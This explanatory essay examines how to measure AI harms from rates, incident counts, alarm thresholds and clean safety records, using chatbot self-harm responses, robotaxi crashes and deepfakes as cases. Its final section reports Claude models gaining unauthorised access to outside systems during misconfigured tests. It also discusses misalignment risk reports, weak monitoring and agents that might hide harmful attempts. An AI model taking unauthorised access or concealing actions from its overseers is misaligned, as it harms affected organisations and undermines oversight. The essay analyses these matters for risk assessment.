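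For other robotaxi companies, analysts have crash counts but little mileage data. They can still compare the mix of crash types, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* does, but percentages of crashes are easy to misread. Per mile, Waymo's cars were hit from behind in two-vehicle crashes 40% less often than human-driven cars, though with 13 crashes the difference could just about be chance. These crashes still made up 20% of Waymo's crashes, compared with 11% of human ones, because Waymo's rates for other kinds of crash were even further below the human rates. The percentages alone could suggest that Waymo's cars brake in ways that surprise other drivers.

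### A question with four parts

Chatbot use has no obvious unit, like the mile for driving, with which to calculate a rate. Mengesha and colleagues start from the question about chatbots and self-harm that they used to search the incident databases. They call it a *monitoring question* and modelled it on the way doctors frame questions about treatments. Its four parts are subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe (SORT).

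The subject and opportunity together define the denominator, which here is the number of conversations in which Americans seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event, a harmful or inadequate response, defines the numerator, and the timeframe is a calendar year. Limiting the subject to teenagers would give a different but equally legitimate question. The format is useful because an analyst has to make such choices openly.

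Nobody publishes the number of these conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the nearest figure, an estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reported this alongside the company's 800 million weekly users, which works out to about 1.2 million people.

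Mengesha and colleagues built their estimate from that percentage in several steps:

1. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024. About 18% were American, and ChatGPT received about 75% of the web traffic to the main chatbots. That implies 140 million × 0.18 / 0.75, or about 34 million Americans using any chatbot each week. By December 2025 the figure was about 243 million.
2. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had one relevant conversation each week. Added up over each year, that gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
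3. From OpenAI's tests, they estimated that ChatGPT's default model gave an undesired response in 60% of such conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.
4. Applying those percentages month by month gives about 2.4 million undesired responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

The rate was therefore 2.4/4, or 60%, in 2024 and 4/12, or 33%, in 2025:

**(4 / 12) / (2.4 / 4) ≈ 0.56**

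Mengesha and colleagues give 0.55, but they print the calculation upside down, as 3/1.7, which is about 1.8. Exposure grew by a factor of 3 and harm by a factor of 1.7, so the rate nearly halved while total harm rose by two-thirds.

They then assign the trend to one of four categories. It is *escalating* if the rate is rising and exposure isn't falling, and *mitigating* if exposure is growing but the rate isn't. If exposure is falling, the trend is *concentrating* when the rate holds steady or rises and *receding* when the rate falls. The chatbot case counts as mitigating.

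To show how sure they are, Mengesha and colleagues allowed each harm estimate to be wrong by a factor of two either way and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They then drew many random values within those limits. This gave weights of 58.6% for mitigating, 9.8% for escalating and 31.6% for "unclassifiable", which covers trends too close to flat to call. A direct calculation from the same limits gives about 82%, 14% and 4%, so the published weights seem to include some further allowance for doubt. In both sets of weights, mitigating is about six times as likely as escalating. The limits are rough judgements, so the weights are less precise than their decimal places suggest.

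### How far one company's figures stretch

Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by a failure percentage, rather than measuring it separately. Dividing harm by exposure therefore largely cancels out the number of users. The rate for 2024 is 60% because they assumed a failure percentage of 60% for that year. The fall in the rate comes almost entirely from OpenAI's test scores for successive models, and the user figures matter mainly for the totals.

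OpenAI chose difficult conversations for these tests because they were likely to make the model fail, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. ABC7 News overlooked this warning when it reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to professional help 9% of the time, a figure apparently derived from the new model's 91% score on the difficult test. Mengesha and colleagues similarly apply the test percentages to all relevant conversations, so 4 million is probably much too high. "Undesired" is also a broad label, covering any reply that doesn't fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines, and the clinicians who graded replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

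The company's tests also give different estimates of how much the model improved. Mengesha and colleagues' percentages imply that undesired responses fell by 87% between GPT-4o, the main model until August 2025, and the October version of GPT-5. But when clinicians compared those two models on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, they found a fall of only 52%.

OpenAI published the 0.15% figure in October 2025, but Mengesha and colleagues apply it to every month from January 2024. A survey they cite found that twice as many American adults used chatbots for health information in 2025 as in 2024, so the share seeking support over suicidal thoughts may also have grown. The figure counts users who show signs of planning or intent, a narrower group than the monitoring question covers. It will also include some false alarms. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged one user in 2,000,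 a third of the 0.15% would be mistakes.

OpenAI also reports that 0.05% of *messages* contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. This figure can't be used to check the 0.15%, because it uses a different denominator and definition. Someone could still quote it to make the problem sound small.

Finally, the assumption that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT became more important over time, because OpenAI's share of use fell from around 80% to around 60%. Chatbots that play characters are a particular worry because their makers design them to agree with the user and they are popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the widely reported deaths.

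Changing the assumptions one at a time shows which of them matter:

| Assumption | Rate in 2025 as a share of the 2024 rate | Undesired responses, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.56 | 2.4 million to 4 million |
| Chatbots fail a tenth as often in real use as in tests | 0.56 | 240,000 to 400,000 |
| The share of users in distress was half as high in 2024 | 0.56 | 1.2 million to 4 million |
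| A third of the 2025 conversations were with chatbots that hadn't improved | 0.70 | 2.4 million to 5.1 million |
| The October model improved only as much as clinicians found | 0.7 to 0.8 | 2.4 million to 5.1–5.9 million |

The rate falls in every row, so "mitigating" is probably the right classification. The size of the fall is much less certain, and the totals could be wrong by a factor of ten. These conclusions also depend on the models' improvement in tests carrying over to real conversations, including the very long ones that preceded several of the deaths.

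Yearly totals also hide reversals within a year, which Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge their method can't detect. Under their paper's assumptions, undesired responses would have peaked at about 600,000 in July 2025 and dropped to about 125,000 in December, close to the level of January 2024. A regulator who read in January 2026 that total harm was rising would have been relying on a trend that had reversed months earlier.

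Better data would have to come from the companies. Anthropic has published tests of how its model Claude handles conversations about suicide and self-harm, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports aggregated data on who uses ChatGPT and how often. Both companies choose what to measure and when to publish it. OpenAI also warns that its future figures may not be comparable with past ones, because its methods of detecting conversations about suicide and self-harm keep changing. A regulator could ask every large chatbot company for the same three numbers each month: how many such conversations took place, how many responses in a random sample of them were undesired, and how many of the users were under 18.

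### Which decisions need which number

The number of incidents can rise while the rate falls, and Waymo's crashes are a simpler example of this than chatbots. In the IIHS study, Waymo's driverless cars had 16 police-reportable crashes in 2023 and 47 in 2024. Their mileage more than quadrupled, so the rate fell by about a third, from 1.75 to 1.18 crashes per million miles.

Anyone who has to deal with the consequences needs to know the total. A crisis line deciding how many counsellors to hire has to plan for the number of people in distress, however much safer each conversation has become. If use triples, the rate has to fall below a third of its old level for total harm to go down. In the chatbot estimate, the rate would have had to fall from 60% to under 20%, but it was 33% in 2025.

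Someone judging a product or a safeguard needs the rate. To find out whether OpenAI's October update worked, a regulator should compare failures per conversation just before and just after it, using the same test. Counting deaths or complaints would mix the effect of the update with the growth in users. A school choosing a chatbot for its pupils needs the rate among teenagers for each product, and none of the figures above provides it.

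Deciding whether to allow a system at all requires comparing it with what people would otherwise do. Some people who confide in a chatbot would have called a friend or a doctor, and others would have told nobody. Mengesha and colleagues therefore say a full analysis should subtract any harm the chatbots prevent, which they don't attempt in their estimate.

This comparison is easier for robotaxis. Suppose a city is considering a fleet that would drive 10 million miles a year. At Waymo's rate in the IIHS study, the fleet would have about 13 police-reportable crashes a year. If every mile replaced a mile of human driving, the city would avoid about 41 crashes, for a net reduction of about 28. But robotaxis also drive empty between passengers, and some of their passengers would otherwise have walked or taken the bus. If the fleet replaced only 3 million miles of human driving, the city would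 avoid about 12 crashes and add about 13, so its total would barely change.

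## Reading trends and deciding when to act

In the early seventeenth century, London's playhouses had to close whenever plague killed more than a set number of people in a week. Agecroft Hall's *Lockdown* and Lotito's *London's Dreadful Visitation* (2023) both put the number at thirty. An April 1604 order from the Privy Council, the monarch's chief advisers, set the same limit and let the players start again once weekly deaths fell back to thirty. But a 1619 royal licence for Shakespeare's old company gives forty, and the Barbers' Company, a London guild that had to stop its own meetings during outbreaks, gives fifty for the early part of the century.

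Ten years before the 1604 order, the Council relied on its own judgement. Its *Privy Council Letter to the Lord Mayor* of February 1594 banned plays within five miles of London until there was "better likelihood and assurance of health". The 1604 order set a fixed number, so anyone who bought the Thursday bill of mortality could work out whether the playhouses would open.

The count didn't have to be accurate for this purpose. If searchers recorded only three-quarters of plague deaths, the playhouses closed at forty real deaths instead of thirty, which was still early in an epidemic. But the rule gave anyone with money in a playhouse a reason to hope that the thirty-first plague death would be recorded as a fever.

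### Setting an alarm

Thirty was a round number, whereas statisticians now usually set an alarm by working out how much a count varies when nothing has changed. Suppose a database averages four incidents of some type a month, and the incidents occur independently. Chance alone will produce nine or more in about 2% of months. Nine is therefore a reasonable alarm for someone watching one type of incident, but someone watching 50 types, each with the same average, should expect about one false alarm a month (50 × 0.021).

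A higher threshold reduces the false alarms but misses more real changes:

| Alarm rule | False alarms across 50 types | Chance of noticing that one type has doubled, from 4 a month to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or more in a month | About 1 a month | 41% each month |
| 11 or more in a month | About 1 every 7 months | 18% each month |
| 20 or more in a quarter | About 1 a quarter | 82% each quarter |

The quarterly rule is the best of these for most purposes. Three monthly checks at a threshold of nine would detect about as many doublings (79%) but raise three times as many false alarms. However, the quarterly rule involves a longer wait, which matters if the harm is severe.

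Most alarms will still be false. If the true rate of one of the 50 incident types has doubled, the monthly threshold of nine produces about 1.05 false alarms and 0.41 true ones in an average month, so 28% of alarms are true.

These figures assume that incidents arrive independently, but AI incidents often don't. One famous deepfake may lead journalists to look for others, and an editor who searches one country's newspapers may find several cases at once. If the same four incidents a month arrived in pairs, nine or more would turn up in about 5% of months, and the 50 types would produce between two and three false alarms a month. The usual level used for comparison also has to rise as use grows.

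The AI Incident Database, for example, added 101 entries between August and October 2025, going by the entry numbers that Atherton gives. The next three quarterly roundups have 108, 109 and, for May to July 2026, 148. The first three counts average 106, and chance would typically move such a count by about 10 either way. The last count is 42 above that average, about four times the typical variation, so it would have exceeded any sensible alarm threshold.

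But these figures count entries added during the quarter, not events that happened in it, and they include older cases from Atherton's searches of the Balkan press. The alarm would have correctly detected a change, but the change may have been in the editing. A similar shift came earlier, around November 2024, when, as Atherton notes, the editors had cleared much of their initial backlog. A chart by date of entry would mix that backlog with new events.

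### Incidents nobody knows about yet

Plotting incidents by the date they happened avoids that problem but always undercounts the most recent months, because many of their incidents have not yet been recorded. A reader who doesn't account for this delay will think that harm has just started to fall.

Older months show how quickly the database fills up. Suppose that, in past years, it had recorded 40% of a month's incidents within a month after they happened. If it now contains 20 incidents for the latest month, the eventual total is probably about 20 / 0.4, or 50. Epidemiologists call this *nowcasting*.

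The estimate is rough because it magnifies chance variation along with the count. A count of 20 is compatible with an average of 12 to 31, so the eventual total could be about 30 to 77. The correction also assumes that the speed of reporting hasn't changed. If a new tool lets editors find 60% of incidents within a month, and the true number stays at 50, they will know of 30. Dividing by the old 40% gives 75, so incidents will appear to have risen by half. The correction also doesn't account for incidents that are never recorded.

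In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham and colleagues corrected two sets of entries from the AI Incident Database this way. For vehicle incidents, the mean reporting delay was 170 days. Their fitted curve implies that half the reports came within about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports raised the mean. The delay runs from the incident to the date of a report, so some of these late reports may be follow-up articles about crashes that were already public.

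Half the delays for deepfakes since 2021 were a day or less. These delays seem to measure the time until an article appeared, but an editor can enter the case far later. The batch that Atherton described in May 2026 includes fake medical advertisements from Croatia and Bulgaria dating from 2024. A correction to the 2024 figures that assumed a one-day delay would have missed them. A better correction would use the date each entry was added to the database.

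### Looking for an unusual mix of reports

Drug-safety offices collect reports of suspected side effects, often without knowing how many people take each medicine. Without that number, they can't calculate a rate, so they look for medicines with a disproportionate share of one kind of report.

Suppose a regulator has 100 reports about chatbot A, of which 30 concern self-harm, and 400 reports about other chatbots, of which 40 do:

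**proportional reporting ratio = (30 / 100) / (40 / 400) = 3**

Self-harm makes up three times as large a share of chatbot A's reports as of the other chatbots' reports. In drug safety, a common rule of thumb is to review a medicine and a side effect if this ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports of the pair, and a statistical test indicates that chance is an unlikely explanation. In a 2001 paper on the method, Stephen Evans and colleagues gave the example of rifabutin, an antibiotic. Of its 55 reports, 41 concerned uveitis, an inflammation of the eye, compared with about one in 800 reports for other medicines.

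The ratio doesn't depend on how many people use chatbot A, because more users would bring more reports of every kind. For the same reason, publicity that makes people report all of A's faults more often doesn't affect it. But publicity about one kind of harm distorts the ratio. After a widely reported lawsuit over a suicide, for example, more users of that chatbot will recognise self-harm and report it.

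Shares also add up to 100%, so an increase in one kind of report can lower another kind's share. If 200 authors complained that chatbot A had copied their books, self-harm's share would fall to 30 of 300 reports and the ratio to 1, even though the chatbot was no safer. A ratio also can't reveal a fault that all chatbots have in common.

To use this method, an AI database would need the product and version in every report, a fixed list of harms, one record per event, and enough reports about comparable products. The AI Incident Database is far from this for deepfakes. Its titles usually name the person impersonated, such as Elton John, because scammers rarely disclose what software they used. For robotaxis the company is known, but there are very few entries. The 108 entries that Atherton listed in February 2026 include five about Waymo, one of which concerns cars that passed stopped school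 buses at least 19 times. There are too few entries about competitors to tell whether one school bus entry in five is a disproportionate share.

### Six phases

Abraham and colleagues aim to replace raw counts with something closer to the phases health agencies announce in an epidemic, such as rapid spread or a steady level. Their method corrects for delay and, where possible, for exposure and press attention. It then assigns each period a phase based on how far the figure is from its long-run average and whether it is rising.

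| Phase | Meaning | Vehicle months (of 128) | Deepfake months (of 103) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | No incidents on record | 73 | 60 |
| Rare occurrence | Occasional incidents at a low rate | 0 | 0 |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents growing faster than use | 16 | 0 |
| Endemic, unmitigated | A steady, high rate | 13 | 0 |
| Endemic, mitigated | Persistent, but at a lower rate and less severe | 26 | 43 |
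| Rare, mitigated | Infrequent and mild | 0 | 0 |

Regulators would only monitor a harm during the first two phases. They would send in investigators immediately if it was expanding rapidly, or if it was endemic and uncontrolled.

The phases are meant to describe incident rates, but Abraham and colleagues had vehicle mileage for only four of the eleven years, so they classified the months by incident counts. The database rarely had more than one or two vehicle incidents a month, so a single incident can change a month's label. A month with one incident is about 0.44 standard deviations above the average, so it can count as unmitigated with a threshold of 0.3 but counts as mitigated with a threshold of 0.5. Abraham and colleagues found that raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 changes the labels of 26 months and reduces the unmitigated share from 30% to 10%. They report using 0.3, but their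 results show 13 unmitigated months, which matches the 10% share for 0.5.

### The vehicle test

Researchers can check the method against vehicle data because California requires companies that test automated cars to report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with the database's 75 vehicle incidents, which run from July 2014 to February 2025. The comparison starts in January 2019. They count 85 months of overlap, although January 2019 to February 2025 is only 74 months.

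The two series hardly moved together: their correlation was 0.123, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. Shifting the database's figures by two months, to allow for slow press coverage, raised it only to 0.199, which chance could still explain.

The phases agreed in 15.3% of months, or 13 of the 85. Chance would have produced agreement in 9.7%, about 8 months. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore:

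**κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062**

That is barely above zero, but the test was hard. The database had no incidents in 46 of the months, and California's reports could never match that because the cars had at least one collision every month. In the other 39 months the two agreed 13 times, which is better than the 8 or so expected by chance but still poor. The sources also cover different events, since California's reports include trivial bumps, while the database covers the whole country and includes Teslas with a driver at the wheel. So the result doesn't prove that the database is a bad record of harmful incidents, but nobody should use it to judge whether robotaxi collisions in California are rising or falling.

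Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi business, took its fleet off the road in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its reported collisions fell from six to eight a month to nearly none, but the average for vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database rose over the following six months. Abraham and colleagues attribute the rise to the surge in press coverage. An official who relied on the database alone might have concluded that the suspension had failed.

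Abraham and colleagues also calculated an incident rate for December 2020 to November 2024, the period with mileage data. The database had 39 incidents and the companies reported 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. The rate fell by an average of 0.023 a month, and they suggest that the incidents on record are due to more driving rather than increasing danger.

That fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the rate had been flat, chance would have produced a slope at least this steep, up or down, about 27% of the time. The data don't show that the rate was flat, either. A fall of 0.023 a month for four years would roughly halve the rate, but 39 incidents are too few to tell whether that happened. The denominator also doesn't match the numerator, because all the miles were driven in California but some of the incidents happened elsewhere.

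Even the direction of the trend in counts depends on which date is assigned to each incident, a choice few readers would notice. Abraham and colleagues found that vehicle incidents rose significantly over the whole period (p = 0.007) when dated by when they happened, but trended downward when dated by when they were reported.

### Deepfakes without a denominator

No regulator counts deepfakes or the people who make them, so Abraham and colleagues needed a stand-in for exposure when they analysed 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They used the number of stars on eight deepfake projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

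A star is a bookmark that shows a programmer found a project interesting and perhaps meant to try it. It doesn't show whether they made any deepfakes, and star counts miss everyone who uses a phone app or pays for an online voice-cloning service. Abraham and colleagues halved the weight of each star every two years, because old tools fall out of use, and added Google searches for "deepfake" as a measure of public attention.

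They then looked for lasting shifts in the number of incidents beyond what stars, searches and a smooth trend over time would predict. They found one that mattered, in March 2022. For the next 43 months the number stayed above its earlier level, at what they estimate was 0.43 standard deviations above the average. They conclude that deepfakes became endemic that month and have remained so.

Something plainly did change. The database had about one deepfake incident every four months before March 2022 and 6.5 a month afterwards. The details are much shakier:

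- The date moves. With other assumptions about how fast stars lose their value, the shift comes in September 2021 or February 2022.
- Abraham and colleagues link the shift to two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion. Both appeared on GitHub in 2023, over a year too late.
- The label depends on the scheme. The six-phase rules class the 43 months as endemic and *mitigated*. Abraham and colleagues call them *unmitigated* in their main text, because they found no evidence that any policy had reduced the risk.

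The last of these matters most because their scheme calls for immediate investigation under one label but not the other. They are open about the choice, and it may well be right, but it rests on their judgement rather than on a measurement.

When the same data are divided more finely, the rules class February to September 2025 as "rare and mitigated", even though the database had 13.2 deepfake incidents a month in that period, more than in any other. The incidents looked few because the number of stars, the denominator, had grown so much. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk had returned to normal or the denominator had simply grown faster than the risk. With a denominator this weak, the second explanation seems at least as likely.

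The same caution applies to their findings on policy. They tested 22 events and report that deepfake risk fell significantly after TikTok tightened its rules in August 2020, while the EU's AI Act and other large initiatives had no such effect. But the database then had about one deepfake incident every three to five months, and they compared the three months before the change with the three months after, so one incident more or less could have produced the result. Their forecasts for the following year range from 2.6 to 16.4 incidents a month, depending on the model.

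### The case for a panel

Abraham and colleagues argue that people who know a technology should read the incident reports, look at the charts, and declare a phase themselves. They don't claim that the statistics are sufficient. In their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, they describe the aim as "structuring expert judgment, not replacing it".

There are good reasons to use expert judgment when interpreting incident trends. People who followed the industry knew that Cruise had stopped driving, so they would not have mistaken the extra press coverage for extra crashes. Experts also know who could act on a warning. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company suspended testing within days, and regulators knew whom to call. By contrast, nobody can recall a face-swapping program that thousands of anonymous people have already copied. Officials also have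 to make decisions before better data are available, as health ministries did during COVID-19 with case counts they knew were incomplete.

There is little evidence that panels would read the trends correctly. Abraham and colleagues demonstrate the idea on the vehicle data, but they appear to have interpreted the data themselves rather than using a panel. They set aside the Teslas, noted where incidents happened, and picked out three turning points: Waymo's first recorded incident in California in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its departure in 2023. They also had hindsight and access to California's figures for comparison, even if they tried not to use them.

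Their reading also assumed that companies don't make their cars more dangerous, so that risk rises and falls with the number of miles driven. This assumption is often reasonable, but a panel that starts from it can detect only changes in how much the cars drive. It would miss a bad software update, which is what a regulator would most want it to catch.

A proper test would cost little. Someone could give the same incident files to five panels that had not seen the collision reports, ask each to date the turning points and name the phases, and compare the answers with California's record and with one another. If each panel gave a different answer, the method would need more work before any government used it.

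### How a blog post became a study

A panel's verdict is also likely to reach more people than the evidence behind it. On 2 February 2026, Atherton posted a roundup of the AI Incident Database's latest 108 entries. Its first heading was "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". The post gave many examples of a recurring kind of scam, in which a faked celebrity or politician recommends an investment, but it contained no rate, denominator or comparison with earlier years.

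Four days later the Guardian ran an article headed "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". On the same day Nawrocki (2026), in *Staying on Guard Against the Growing Use of Deepfakes*, told readers in the payments business that the database had documented more than a hundred deepfake incidents in three months. But going by their titles, about a quarter of the 108 entries are scams that used faked faces or voices. Others involve a cat run over by a robotaxi, a clarinet that school security software mistook for a gun, and a prankster who asked a drive-through system for 18,000 cups of water. Some of the incidents had happened years earlier. Nawrocki also called investment scams the fastest-growing use of deepfakes, though the post had not measured growth. Three days later TechCentral.ie published *Deepfake fraud is increasingly widespread, according to study* (2026).

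The claim may be true. Police and banks in many countries have complained of the same scams, and an editor who has read hundreds of such reports is worth listening to. But within a week, people were presenting the editor's impression as a research finding, although no one had collected new evidence.

Abraham and colleagues use this story to argue for panels, since the public clearly wants such declarations and somebody should make them carefully. But the story is also a reason to worry about panels, because "endemic and unmitigated" would be more newsworthy coming from an official body than from a blog post, and few news reports would add that the exposure figure came from bookmarks on a programming site.

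A panel could reduce the risk by stating the limits of its verdict in the sentence people will quote. For example, "Reports of deepfake fraud have risen sharply since 2022; we don't know how much of this is better reporting" is hard to turn into a false headline. The panel should also publish how its members voted and give each verdict an expiry date, so that people are less likely to quote it three years later.

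### Matching the action to the evidence

A rise in reports is good enough evidence for some actions and not for others:

| Action | Is a rise in reports enough? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the new reports and removing duplicates | Yes | Nothing |
| Asking companies for logs and usage figures | Yes | Nothing |
| Inspecting a company | Usually | The rise should concern that company's product |
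| Surveying the public | Yes | A harm that victims can recognise |
| Warning users | Sometimes | Confirmed cases, and advice that does no damage if the rise is false |
| Suspending or banning a product | No | A confirmed defect, or a harm rate worse than the alternative's |
| Declaring that a law has worked | No | Rates before and after, and a similar group the law did not affect |

Whether an alarm justifies an action depends on how much the action would cost if the alarm were false. The monthly alarm is real 28% of the time, so a $5,000 inquiry is worth opening if catching a real problem early would save more than about $18,000. On the same evidence, suspending a product at a cost of $10 million would have to save about $36 million. If the inquiry then raised the chance of a real problem to 90%, the suspension would need to save only about $11 million. It therefore makes sense to start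 with the cheap steps, which also produce evidence for deciding whether to take the expensive ones.

Some events are serious enough to act on without waiting for a trend. Uber and Cruise each took their self-driving cars off the road after a single crash. Alarm statistics are for harms too small or too common for a single case to prompt that response, such as scams, wrongful rejections or bad medical advice.

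For those, a regulator could write its whole procedure in advance, as the Privy Council did. Suppose it usually receives 12 reports a quarter of chatbots giving dangerous medical advice. It could announce that if it receives 20 or more, it will check for duplicates and old events within a week. If at least 20 recent cases remain, it will ask the companies for usage figures and a random sample of conversations. If the sample shows a higher failure rate than the previous one, it will inspect. It will close the inquiry after two quarters below 20.

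## What a record without catastrophes can prove

An alarm set at 20 reports a quarter is useless for a disaster that has never happened, because the only record is a run of years without one. Even a long run is weaker evidence of safety than most people expect, especially for AI, but companies and officials may be tempted to treat it as proof.

### The rule of three

Suppose a country has used powerful AI for five years without a catastrophe, meaning here an event that kills thousands of people. Let r be the true average number of catastrophes a year. If they happen independently and r stays constant, the chance of getting through n years without one is e^(−rn). Statisticians usually take as the upper limit the rate at which a clean record would turn up only 5% of the time:

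**e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n**

This is the *rule of three*. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in 1983 in "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons to remember it. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without a death may still be using a technique that kills 3% of patients.

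After five years without a catastrophe, the upper limit on the rate is 3/5, or 0.6 catastrophes a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one catastrophe in any one year is 1 − e^(−0.6), or 45%. Thirty years without a catastrophe would lower the limit to 0.1 a year, and 300 years would lower it to 0.01. Showing that the rate is below one per thousand years would take about 3,000 comparable years without a catastrophe.

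The true rate may be far below the limit. But a country that averaged one catastrophe every seven years would still have about an even chance of going five years without one.

Counting conversations instead of years doesn't help. If people hold 100 billion conversations a year, the limit after five years is 3 catastrophes per 500 billion conversations, or 0.6 for the next year, as before. If use is growing, the limit is higher. With use doubling every year, the record offers no reassurance about the sixth year. The first five years contain 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 times the first year's conversations, and the sixth year alone contains 32 times the first year's, so the limit for the sixth year is 3 × 32/31, or about 3.1 catastrophes.

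### What people knew beforehand

The rule can also overstate risk. If none of ten kinds of catastrophe has happened in five years, the limit for each is 0.6 a year, and the ten limits add up to 6 a year. But applying the rule to all ten kinds together still gives a limit of 0.6, because the country has had five years without a catastrophe of any kind. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such limits compounds their pessimism.

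*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends starting from what people already knew about the danger and then adjusting for the clean record. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that catastrophes come once in 10 years or once in 1,000. Five years without a catastrophe would happen 61% of the time at the higher rate and 99.5% of the time at the lower one, so the official should now put the chance of the higher rate at 38%, down from 50%. A more optimistic colleague who started at 5% should now be at about 3%. The ratio between their estimates has grown slightly, from 10 to about 12.

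That is a more honest use of five years without a catastrophe than quoting 0.6, but it also shows how little those years contribute. The conclusions depend almost entirely on the reasons the two officials had for their starting figures.

### Why the years don't add up for AI

The 3,000 years have to be comparable, and AI systems change too fast for that. A model that has been in use for two months without a catastrophe has a record of only a sixth of a year, which gives an upper limit of 18 catastrophes a year. Getting a lower limit requires evidence from older models.

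Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) addresses *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. It argues, partly from experience with earlier models, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in newer ones. It also lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.

One rough way to allow for change is to give each year half the weight of the year after it. The five years then count as 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16, or about 1.9 years, and the limit is about 1.5 a year. More clean years would barely lower the limit, because the sum never exceeds two. The choice of a half is arbitrary, but with any fixed discount, a longer clean record eventually stops lowering the limit by much.

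About 440 nuclear reactors operate around the world, each with its own equipment and crew, so engineers can collect 3,000 reactor-years of experience in about seven years. AI has fewer separate cases than its heavy use suggests, because all the decisions made by one model share that model's faults. Suppose hospitals use one model for a million decisions a day and go 300 days without a fatal error. If those 300 million decisions are treated as independent trials, the upper limit on the rate is one fatal error per 100 million decisions.

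Every hospital is using the same model. If a bad update would make it fail everywhere on the same day, a 300-day record contains only 300 trials. With no failures, that record can rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about one day in 100. A fault that occurs on average once in 1,000 days would have a 74% chance of not appearing in the record, yet could affect a million decisions at once when it did occur.

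Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a smaller example of incidents with a shared cause. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that one outside partner had built. The model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the real internet.

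Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe. The incident rate depends on which transcripts are counted. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. Anthropic's first search covered only the roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test, and it found three incidents, or one in 47,000. For estimating how often a supplier of tests makes such a mistake, the number of independent trials is closer to the number of suppliers, which is presumably small.

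The first search also missed the fourth incident, from January 2026, because it overlooked a set of transcripts of sessions with internet access. A count of zero is only as reliable as the search that produced it. Everyone would notice thousands of deaths, but the theft of a model or a weakness that an agent planted in widely used software could go unnoticed for years. If only half of such events are detected, the limit after five years with none recorded doubles to 1.2 a year.

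### When a system is too weak to do harm

In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that Anthropic's deployed models would contribute to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions as very low, though not negligible. By August 2026, the company had raised its rating for misalignment to "low" (blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026), even though the record without a catastrophe had grown longer.

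METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the August rating. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk had been low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and to its alignment training, which is meant to make models pursue the intended aims.

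Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They described their review as relatively lightweight, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

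A record without serious harm doesn't show whether AI agents never attempt it or attempt it and fail. Suppose a company's agents carry out 100 million tasks a year and attempt something seriously harmful in one task per million, or 100 times a year. If they are too weak to succeed, their record is as clean as it would be if they never tried. If a stronger successor has the same tendency and succeeds one time in ten, the company will have ten serious incidents in the first year.

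In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan drew a more hopeful lesson in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They argue that agents' bad behaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and poor at hiding what they did. If abilities grow gradually, people will see dangerous tendencies in time to correct them. The Hugging Face breach supports this, since it alarmed governments and companies without injuring anyone.

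The argument has a gap, because an agent that hid its actions well wouldn't be among the known cases. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. An early warning helps only if somebody fixes the problem before the next models arrive.

### When one loss outweighs all the others

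Even a record that includes some large losses can be misleading. Harms are *heavy-tailed* when rare events are so large that they account for much of the total harm.

Suppose an insurer pays $3 million in ordinary claims on its AI policies each year and also faces a 1% annual chance of a $1 billion claim. Its true average cost is $13 million a year, because the rare claim adds an average of $10 million. About 90% of ten-year records will contain no billion-dollar claim, and an insurer estimating from such a record will put its average cost at $3 million, less than a quarter of the true figure. If the large claim then arrives in year eleven, it will cost about 33 times as much as the previous ten years combined. An insurer with one billion-dollar claim in its ten-year record would make the opposite mistake and estimate $103 million a year.

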